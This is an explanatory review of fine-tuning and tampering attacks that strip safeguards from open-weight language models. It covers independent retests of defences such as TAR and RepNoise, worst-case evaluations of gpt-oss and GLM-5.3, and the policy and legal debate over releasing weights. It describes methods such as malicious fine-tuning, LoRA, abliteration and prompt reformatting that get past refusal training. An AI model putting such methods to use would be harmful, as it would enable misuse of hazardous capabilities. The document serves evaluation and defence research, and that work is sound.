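An example with a single weight shows why the number of fine-tuning steps in a test matters. Suppose a defence puts the released model on a nearly flat stretch of harmful loss that is 1 unit wide and has a slope of 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves the weight by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so crossing the stretch takes 100 steps. After 50 steps, the weight is halfway across and the harmful loss has fallen by only 0.05, so the defence passes a test that stops there. In a 200-step test, the weight reaches the end of the flat stretch after 100 steps. If the slope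 beyond it is 2, the next step lowers the loss by about 0.4, eight times as much as the first 50 steps combined, and the defence fails.

The defender could make the stretch twice as wide, but the attacker could then train for twice as long. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that a defence cannot rely on out-training the attacker, who chooses how long to train after the defence is set. They borrow a check from earlier work on attacks against machine-learning systems, in which the tester doubles the length of an attack to see whether it succeeds more often. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

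### Repeating the attacks on RepNoise and TAR

Most results for release-time defences come from the people who designed them. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested two of these defences, RepNoise and TAR, and reached very different conclusions. They chose these two because both original papers clearly specified the kind of attacker they assumed and what would count as failure. They repeated the original attacks on the published protected models, mostly staying within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

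The RepNoise tests presented the training examples in the same order every time. As their first change, Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range of these five runs, but at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as an attacked model with no defence.

TAR also held up less well in independent tests than first reported. Tamirisa and colleagues had presented it as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered. In their tests, two of three attacks left the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing, and the third raised it to about 45%. The model had scored about 70% before TAR. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%. The best run matters more than the typical one because an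 attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

Other ordinary changes had similar effects. Replacing the designers' code with a widely used training library made attacks on both defences more consistent, and the RepNoise model was then as vulnerable as the unprotected one. A small change in training settings made an attack on TAR succeed reliably, where before it had sometimes failed.

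Qi and colleagues raised the WMDP accuracy of the first published TAR model from about 25% to over 45% without any training, by changing how the questions were presented and scored. The standard method presents each question as plain text and checks which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability. They instead put the questions into the chat format the model normally receives, then had GPT-4o and human readers pick out the answer from what it wrote. Much of the knowledge was still in the model, but the standard method did not reveal it.

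The second version of TAR, which Tamirisa's team had retrained on cleaned data, no longer gained accuracy in the chat format. But it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. Qi and colleagues used another language model, GPT-2, to measure how unpredictable the answers were. This measure, called perplexity, is higher for less fluent text. It was 3.8 for the unprotected model, 5.0 for the first TAR version and 16.4 for the second.

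The damage extended well beyond biology. The table compares the unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the second TAR version before any attack. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Unprotected | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 22.2 | 32.2 |
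| HEx-PHI, harmful requests answered | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The TAR model failed almost completely on GSM8K, which requires several sentences of working. Its MMLU score fell by about 11 points, a loss a developer might accept for a model with dangerous knowledge, but MMLU only requires the model to choose a letter. The model also answered more harmful requests than it had before TAR, perhaps because the training that suppressed its biology knowledge had weakened its refusals.

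### Averages and the worst case

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in the conference version of their paper that neither RepNoise nor TAR had removed the information it was meant to remove. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on a small set of harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. The TAR model regained much of its accuracy on hazardous biology after training on text that TAR's designers had selected as safe to retain. Both defences therefore fail the relearning test that the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models pass.

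The same version also objects to how Tamirisa's team averaged its results over 28 attacks. In the biology tests, 20 of these were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA, which both teams found could break the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 30% accuracy and two raise it to 65%. The average is 32.5%, which makes the defence look strong even though either of those two attacks recovers the knowledge.

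Qi and colleagues accept that RepNoise and TAR may make attacks harder for some attackers and that later versions may do better. They object to claims that are broader than the tests behind them. They compare a defence to a household safe, which may be certified only to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Such a certificate is useful because it specifies the attacker, the tools and the time.

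### Tampering as a way to measure

Evaluators can also use the attacks that defeat a safeguard to measure how deeply it has changed the model. Most safety tests only vary the prompt, so they find some of a model's bad behaviour but can miss the worst if it takes a prompt that nobody has thought of. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, propose altering the weights and activations as well, much as engineers design a building for loads several times greater than it will carry.

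Researchers used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model from each method. They added a published TAR model, for a total of 65 models, and tested each one against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

To compare the models before the attacks, they calculated an unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{(h_0-h)-(u_0-u)}{h_0-0.25}.$$

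Here $h$ is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, $u$ is an average of three general tests, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. A score of 1 means that the model can only guess on hazardous questions and has lost no general ability. Representation rerouting, the method behind circuit breaking, lowered $h$ from 0.70 to 0.26 and $u$ from 0.65 to 0.64, for a score of $(0.44-0.01)/0.45 = 0.96$. TAR lowered $h$ to 0.28, but $u$ fell to 0.27, so its score was 0.09.

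The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy in per cent for the best version from several of the methods.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |

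Tampering added 40 points to the accuracy of the model protected by representation rerouting, although a developer who tested it with prompts alone would conclude that the hazardous knowledge had gone. No fine-tuning attack in the study lasted longer than 16 steps, and a single step added more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Researchers on the team from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, also tried a prompt attack that they had kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. A tampering test can therefore give a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might bring out, which makes it useful even for models whose weights stay private. But every model in the study descended from the same 8-billion-parameter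 Llama, so the pattern may differ for other models.

TAR resisted tampering better than any other method, but Che and colleagues call this unremarkable because the protected model could barely hold a conversation. TAR's 36% also seems to conflict with the 60% and more that Qi's team reached. The difference is probably due to the length of the attacks, since Qi's ran for up to 1,000 steps. As with the flat stretch, a defence can hold for 16 steps and fail well before 1,000. The SpecDef paper reports a similar result from attacks on TAR at several learning rates.

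### A search for each model's weakest point

*TamperBench* goes further by searching for the attack settings that do the most damage to each model. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used nine kinds of attack, including harmless fine-tuning, several forms of malicious fine-tuning and a direct change to the activations. For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth.

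All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and the unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts, was usually the most damaging attack, and its strongest form averaged 0.84. Ordinary malicious fine-tuning was close behind, at 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, so the high scores do not depend on an unusual attack.

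TAR again stood out among the five protected models, lowering the worst case by 0.12 compared with unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from ignoring the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. The limit on lost ability is measured from each model's own score before the attack, so an attack on TAR could count as successful even if the model then scored only about 0.16. An attacker would gain little from a model this weak, but few developers would want to publish one.

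CRL, which extends representation rerouting, reduced the accidental weakening of safeguards but didn't stop deliberate attacks. After harmless fine-tuning, the model with CRL had an average score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model (lower is better). After malicious attacks, both models averaged 0.85.

Hossain's team also built seven defences themselves, using the settings recommended in the original papers, and applied each to three models. With four of the defences, including Booster and SDD, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine that disturbs only selected layers, lowered the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 0.10, about what guessing would give, but the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

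Because recommended settings may not suit every model, the researchers tuned Booster and a version of TAR to each model, using a weakened attack that was short and contained mostly harmless data. Booster then did much better against this attack. The StrongREJECT score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. Tuning also usually reduced the loss of ability. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, however, every version of both defences ended at 0.82 or above.

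Booster was designed for a fine-tuning service that receives mostly harmless data, and the weakened attack is close to that situation. The test therefore supports the original claim for Booster, at least on some models, but it does not support relying on Booster once the weights are public and the attacker chooses the data.

### Seventy-two longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker changes only the length of training. They protected four chat models with Vaccine, vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA), Booster, CTRAP, SDD and an unlearning method adapted to suppress harmful answers. VAA uses a trial run of harmful fine-tuning to find which safety examples the model forgets. It then emphasises those examples while training the model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly.

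The attack made three passes through the same harmful examples. The team ran it at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models, and measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points during training. They trained undefended versions of the same models in the same way. Harmfulness was the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 requests the attacker had not trained on, and ability was the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

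All 72 runs ended with a model more harmful than the one released. The average rise in harmfulness was 0.372, and individual rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. A rise of 0.022 is hardly a successful attack, so the 72 runs were not all clear successes. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. After three passes on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

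Some attacks increased a model's general accuracy as well as its harmfulness. An attack on Llama-2-7B with Vaccine raised harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393 and general accuracy from 45.1% to 53.7%. The defence had apparently suppressed some ability that the attack restored.

VAA on Zephyr-7B was the exception, with harmfulness never exceeding 0.069 at any checkpoint or learning rate. But the defended model was again less capable. It started at 42.5% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model, and fell to 37.8% by the end of the strongest attack. VAA was less effective on the other models. On Llama-3.1, its final harmfulness score was close to that of the undefended model, as were those of the other defences.

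In several runs, harmfulness rose while ability fell. This is the intended result for CTRAP, a self-destruction defence. With CTRAP on Zephyr at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and accuracy fell from 57.4% to 50.1%. That is a relative loss of 13%, slightly more than *TamperBench* allows, but the model kept most of its accuracy. VAA on Qwen3-8B came closer to self-destruction, although it was not designed to do so. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, roughly what guessing would give on four-option questions. Whether a defence is meant to block harmful training or to make it destructive is evidently a poor guide to what it will do on a particular model.

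The experiment has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They ran each attack only once at each learning rate, so chance may have affected the results, a concern that the RepNoise and TAR tests also raised. They used one harmful dataset and chose several of the defence configurations using the same ability questions on which they later reported results. They tested none of the defences that try to remove harmful information, such as RepNoise. The attacks lasted only three passes, so VAA on Zephyr might still fail under a longer attack.

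*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that some defended models also give harmful answers under methods that involve no fine-tuning. The paper proposes abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates one of these methods, abliteration, while training the defence, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding ART to TAR lowered the success rate of abliteration from 83% to 67% and that of fine-tuning from 50% to 43%. Used alone, ART did nothing against fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues present ART as a first step and think robust protection will require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

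### What defenders can reply

A model that resists for 400 steps is harder to misuse than one that gives way after 50, even if both end up equally harmful, so designers of defences can accept most of these results and still argue that delay has value. A safe that takes fifteen minutes to open is useful because someone may notice the burglar and call the police. Nobody interrupts an attacker who trains a downloaded model at home, so a delay helps only if the extra training costs more than the attacker is willing to spend.

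In these tests, the delay was often too short for that. In most of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about as much training as in the undefended model. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has given much longer-lasting protection in its designers' tests, but none of the independent studies described here tested a filtered model. Their results therefore count mainly against defences added after pretraining.

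Another reply is that most people who misuse a model are not experts. TAR may well stop someone who follows one recipe and gives up when it fails, since it did make some training settings unreliable. The tuned version of Booster also protected against a weak attack. These results matter more than a worst-case table suggests, especially where the concern is accidental damage. They are less reassuring about deliberate misuse, because an unskilled attacker can use an altered model that someone more skilled has already published.

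The strongest reply to these results is that nearly all the tested models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, which makes them far smaller than the best open-weight models. Hossain's team made a limited check on two larger models and found that size alone gave no protection. After LoRA training on harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

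But neither of the larger models had a special defence, so the check cannot show whether defences work better at that scale. They might, since Glarou and Jaggi's suppression of medical knowledge lasted longer in larger models. However, defending a large model might take too much compute, because methods such as TAR have to simulate hundreds of attacks on the full model. Until someone tests a defended model with at least 70 billion parameters, the small-model results are the best evidence available, and they give no reason to expect the defences to succeed.

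### What a sound test needs

Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, outside testers found that the best defences last only several hundred steps. Part of this gap exists because papers make broad claims after testing only a few attacks, and better testing before a model's release could close that part.

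A useful claim about a defence first specifies the attacker it covers, including the kinds of tampering allowed and the largest attack budget. Tests then have to search for attacks within those limits and repeat each one with different random seeds. Qi's team also wants attacks designed for each defence, because a general attack may miss a weakness that is obvious to someone who knows how the defence works. The main result should be the worst case. An average can accompany it if variants of the same attack are not counted as separate attacks.

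Testers should continue each attack well past the point the defence was designed to withstand, taking measurements along the way. They must also put an undefended model through the same training, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the attack was weak. They need to measure the defended model's ability at release, to show what honest users lose, and again during the attack, to show what the attacker gets. The tests should include tasks that require written answers, because multiple-choice exams missed most of the damage that TAR caused.

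Results measured throughout an attack are harder to compare than a single final score. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, reduce them to one number by multiplying safety by ability at each point and taking the area under the resulting curve:

$$\mathrm{TRI} = \int_0^T \mathrm{Safety}(t)\,\mathrm{Capability}(t)\,dt.$$

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral, $t$ is the training step and $T$ is the length of the attack. In the experiments, safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The reported TRI values lie between 0 and 1, so they appear to be averages over the attack.

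Suppose a model starts with a safety score of 0.75, the level expected from guessing, and a capability score of 0.6, giving a product of 0.45. If the defence fails and safety drops to 0.3, the product drops to 0.18. Over a 500-step attack, the product averages 0.207 if the defence fails at step 50 and 0.396 if it fails at step 400. If tested only at the end, both models would score 0.18.

Dahlgren and Muhamed measured eleven models every 100 steps and multiplied safety by capability, which keeps a broken model from looking safe. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence, scored highest at 0.358. Llama-3-8B-Instruct protected by latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during safety training, scored 0.321. The undefended model they used for comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored almost the same, at 0.316. TAR scored lowest, with 0.145 in their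 table and 0.161 in their text. Its average safety was high, at 0.917, but only because the model got more questions wrong than guessing would, and its average capability was 0.144.

However, the measure lowers a model's score whenever its ability falls during an attack, which is what a self-destruction defence is meant to cause. A model that worked perfectly until someone attacked it and then became useless would score badly, although the attacker would have gained nothing. Averaging also hides the moment that matters most to attackers, who can stop training whenever the model is both harmful and capable. The area under the curve is a good summary of how long an anchoring defence holds, but for self-destruction defences, the highest harmfulness reached while the model keeps most of its ability would be more informative.

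Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions per test, so each score has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. Small differences in their ranking, such as the one between latent adversarial training and no defence, could be due to chance.

Developers of open-weight models could run such tests themselves before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which provides software for this purpose, found no sign in public documents that leading developers thoroughly test their models with the safeguards removed. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 do not mention tampering attacks.

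## What weak tamper resistance means for releasing open weights

A developer who publishes weights should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and should judge the release by what the model can do without them. Independent tests of defences such as TAR and Booster give little reason to assume otherwise. A developer could make an exception if a defence had withstood the largest attack that the feared attacker could realistically carry out, and the model still worked well. So far no defence added after pretraining has met that standard.

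The attack budget that is realistic to assume depends on the harm. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. When OpenAI's researchers studied the misuse of their own open-weight model, they assumed an attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing, roughly 10,000 times as much or more. Resistance to the cheap attack is worth having if the worry is a curious teenager, but the developer of a model that might help someone build a biological weapon has to plan for the expensive attack too.

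Filtering the training data can also change the release decision, but the developer has to test the filtered model by fine-tuning it on the removed subject and by putting relevant papers in its prompt.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, but a determined attacker would use a modified version.

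OpenAI fine-tuned the model in two ways. One run rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without lowering its general ability. Other runs used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to try to raise its ability in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and OpenAI's own best training methods, but who could not have trained a comparable model from scratch.

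The researchers chose the two subjects from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, the framework's "High" capability level means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The framework also covers AI that improves itself, but the researchers left that out because they judged gpt-oss to be far from the High level there.

They compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers. The table shows the results of four biology tests.

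| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is seldom written down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Diagnosing failed experiments | Worse | Clearly better |

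The third test shows why the released version is the wrong one to examine. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had given it extra training for that skill. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1.

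Fine-tuning for cybersecurity achieved very little. The researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model scored zero without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches.

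An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how these results informed the release decision. OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. An internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that attackers could not reach that level. On the question of release, OpenAI found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

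The first answer relies heavily on OpenAI's earlier judgment that o3 was below High. If that was right, a model that does no better than o3 should also be below High. This seems reasonable, but in SecureBio's tests the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3, so there was little margin. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had also begun to treat another of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The result supported releasing this model at that time, but it gave no reason to expect that the next open model would pass.

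### What the test could have missed

This kind of test can easily underestimate an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and patchy, covering cryptography puzzles well but containing no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only simple tools. They also did not pretrain it further on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out, which might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning cannot.

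Later attackers will have better methods. The developer of a closed model can repeat its tests when a new technique appears and withdraw the model if the results change, but the gpt-oss weights will still be available when someone can train them on the output of a much stronger model or run them inside better software. The danger is partly limited because by then the same attacker can probably download a better open model and has little reason to use gpt-oss. New methods are more worrying when a model remains the best open model available, or when they improve every open model at once.

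The comparison with other open models is also biased, but against OpenAI. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival models for harm, so they underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. So when an unmodified rival matched the fine-tuned gpt-oss, the case that the release added little was stronger than the scores alone suggest.

A more basic problem with judging releases by their *marginal risk*, the difference between the harm expected with a release and without it, is that small increases add up. Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a test of hazardous skills, and five developers in turn each release a model that scores four points higher than the last. Each can truthfully say that it added little, yet anyone can now download a model that scores 60%. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

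They also think even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace. They write that safe releases will probably need new approaches. Their first example is preventing users from tuning a model towards certain tasks, for which they cite work by Henderson, Tamirisa, Huang and their colleagues. Independent testers have found the methods in that work inadequate.

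### What other developers did in 2026

When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field around the end of 2025, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. The best-documented release since then is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which took a different precaution.

Z.ai said in August 2026 that it would hold back its new model's weights for two weeks, while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it worked with vetted security partners during that time. It then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone modify them. Baptista and Chen list the protections Z.ai described: systems that screen risky requests,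 monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, which is the only one of the three that is part of the weights.

Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of attempts but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. In another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. Anthropic has an interest in such findings, but they agree with what researchers without that interest have found in other open models.

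Governments have started testing open-weight models as well. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), came out on 23 July. The Chinese developer Moonshot had announced that it would release the model's weights at the end of that month, so the assessment could still influence the release. To estimate the worst case, though, testers would have to fine-tune the model for harm, as OpenAI did.

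### How far behind open models are

Release decisions matter more when open models are close behind closed ones, and in the summer of 2026 they were months behind. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

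The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the higher one from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI estimates that one of these attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests and the networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be smaller.

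Other estimates are similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model equal to a six-month-old closed model overall and a four-month-old one on cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to assess the later GLM-5.3. The gap nearly disappeared on one of Anthropic's tests. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too risky for general release in April. The difference could easily be due to chance.

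Open models are also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

An ability usually appears first in a closed model, whose developer can watch for misuse and ban accounts, and some months later in an open-weight model, which anyone can run unobserved. Defenders can use those months to prepare. Because tamper resistance is weak, refusal training in the open-weight model gives them very little extra time.

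### The case for releasing unless the added risk is clear

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, is among those who put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him arguing that it makes no sense to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models already perform, and accusing the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that openness makes technology safer by exposing it to scrutiny, and that open models make cyber defence easier.

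The best argument for this view is that if a criminal can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one deprives honest users without hindering the criminal. The loss to honest users is considerable. AISI, which takes the risks seriously, notes that people can run open models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. Z.ai made a similar argument for GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should not have to depend on a few closed companies for defensive tools.

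The argument needs evidence that a real substitute exists, of the kind the gpt-oss study provides. It is strongest for a model of average capability among open models. The developer of the most capable open model can't use it, because nobody can download an equal. Some people instead point to human expertise as the substitute. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the bugs that advanced models find, but a model would still help people who lack those skills.

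Supporters can also point to the record so far. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed in early October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence, since some people had expected worse. But a month is a short time, and when attackers run a model on private machines, its developer has no record of the attack, so investigators may not learn which model was used.

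Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privacy is the main attraction of open models for criminals. On this view, criminals need help with many tasks across a long operation, so a weaker model they can run themselves may be more useful than a stronger one behind a monitored service. If Saxe is right, comparing an open model with the best closed one understates what the open release adds, and the fair comparison is with other tools that criminals can use unobserved.

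### The case for holding back above a threshold

Anthropic acted on the opposite presumption with Mythos Preview. It first gave the model only to trusted defenders because it expected other developers to reach the same ability soon. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its models that are most capable of exploiting security flaws. In August 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art.

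These are closed models, but the reasoning applies with more force to open weights, because a developer can delay publishing them but can't take them back once they are published. When the size of the danger is uncertain, this is a reason to wait, provided the developer learns something in the meantime or others use the time to prepare. The more than 10,000 vulnerabilities found are evidence that defenders can use the time, though some may not have been repaired.

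Waiting achieves little if another developer publishes an equivalent model anyway. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Mythos Preview. Either side can cite that gap, because four months of repairs are valuable but the restriction did not stop the ability from spreading. Z.ai's two-week delay allowed some testing, but organisations often need longer than that to install a fix. Sacks has a point that the companies favouring restricted access also sell closed models and would benefit from restrictions on open ones, although a commercial motive doesn't show that the warnings are wrong.

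If a developer tests the released version of a model against a threshold, refusals will hide some of what the model can do, as they did when gpt-oss scored zero. A sensible rule would instead compare the threshold with the best score testers can get after removing the safeguards and fine-tuning for the harmful task. It would also leave some margin for attackers to improve over the following year.

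### The case for combining partial measures

Casper and colleagues would rather improve safeguards than choose between publishing and withholding weights. They want developers to filter training data, train for tamper resistance, test how well models withstand tampering, widen access in stages and track altered copies. AISI also thinks several strategies could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination, but stresses that none guarantees safety.

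A developer can widen access to a model by starting with a small group of testers, or by offering fine-tuning through its own service and watching what customers try to do. It can also split the model, so that users run some layers on their own machines and the developer keeps the rest. The developer can then still withdraw the model, but the two parts have to communicate for every word generated, which slows the model down. Nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers of a large model. Encryption that would let people use a model without seeing its weights currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

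The best argument for combining measures is that they fail in different circumstances. Filtering makes a subject slow to relearn but doesn't help when the attacker supplies the documents. Early access exposes problems while the developer can still act on them, and tracking shows what people do with the model afterwards. If three measures each stop half of all would-be attackers and their failures are unrelated, only one attacker in eight gets past all three.

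Protections on open weights often fail together. One skilled person can undo them and upload the result, and everyone who downloads that copy gets past the refusals, the tamper resistance and any filter at once. For those people, three layers are no better than one. The case for layers depends on including at least one measure that a shared copy doesn't defeat, or on making such copies hard to find. A long delay before release meets the first condition, because a copy shared later doesn't undo the time defenders have already had.

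The three camps disagree more about what to do when facts are missing than about the facts themselves. OpenAI used elements of all three approaches in its decision on gpt-oss. It set a capability threshold, compared the model with existing alternatives and filtered some of the training data.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two requirements.

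That exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Providers of these models, even those who publish the weights, have to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers are due to follow a year later.

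The Act's articles do not mention tamper resistance. Signatories to the accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to use safety measures that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to take account of how they will release the model. They also agree that evaluators should draw out a model's abilities about as well as realistic misusers could, which for open weights would seem to require testing fine-tuned versions. But the code sets no attack budget, so each company has to decide what is robust enough. The code is also voluntary, and Meta, then the best-known Western publisher of open weights, declined to sign it.

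Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, with duties covering the modification, if the extra training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Malicious fine-tuning uses far less. The attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models took only about 0.2% of the processor time used to train one of them, and a direct edit that removes refusals takes even less. The person who makes such a change may be breaking other laws, but does not take on a model provider's duties under this test.

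California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European figure. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they deploy a new model. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify, so it covers publishing weights. But it lets developers choose their tests and does not require them to test a fine-tuned version. Someone who uses modest computing power to fine-tune another company's model does not count as a frontier developer.

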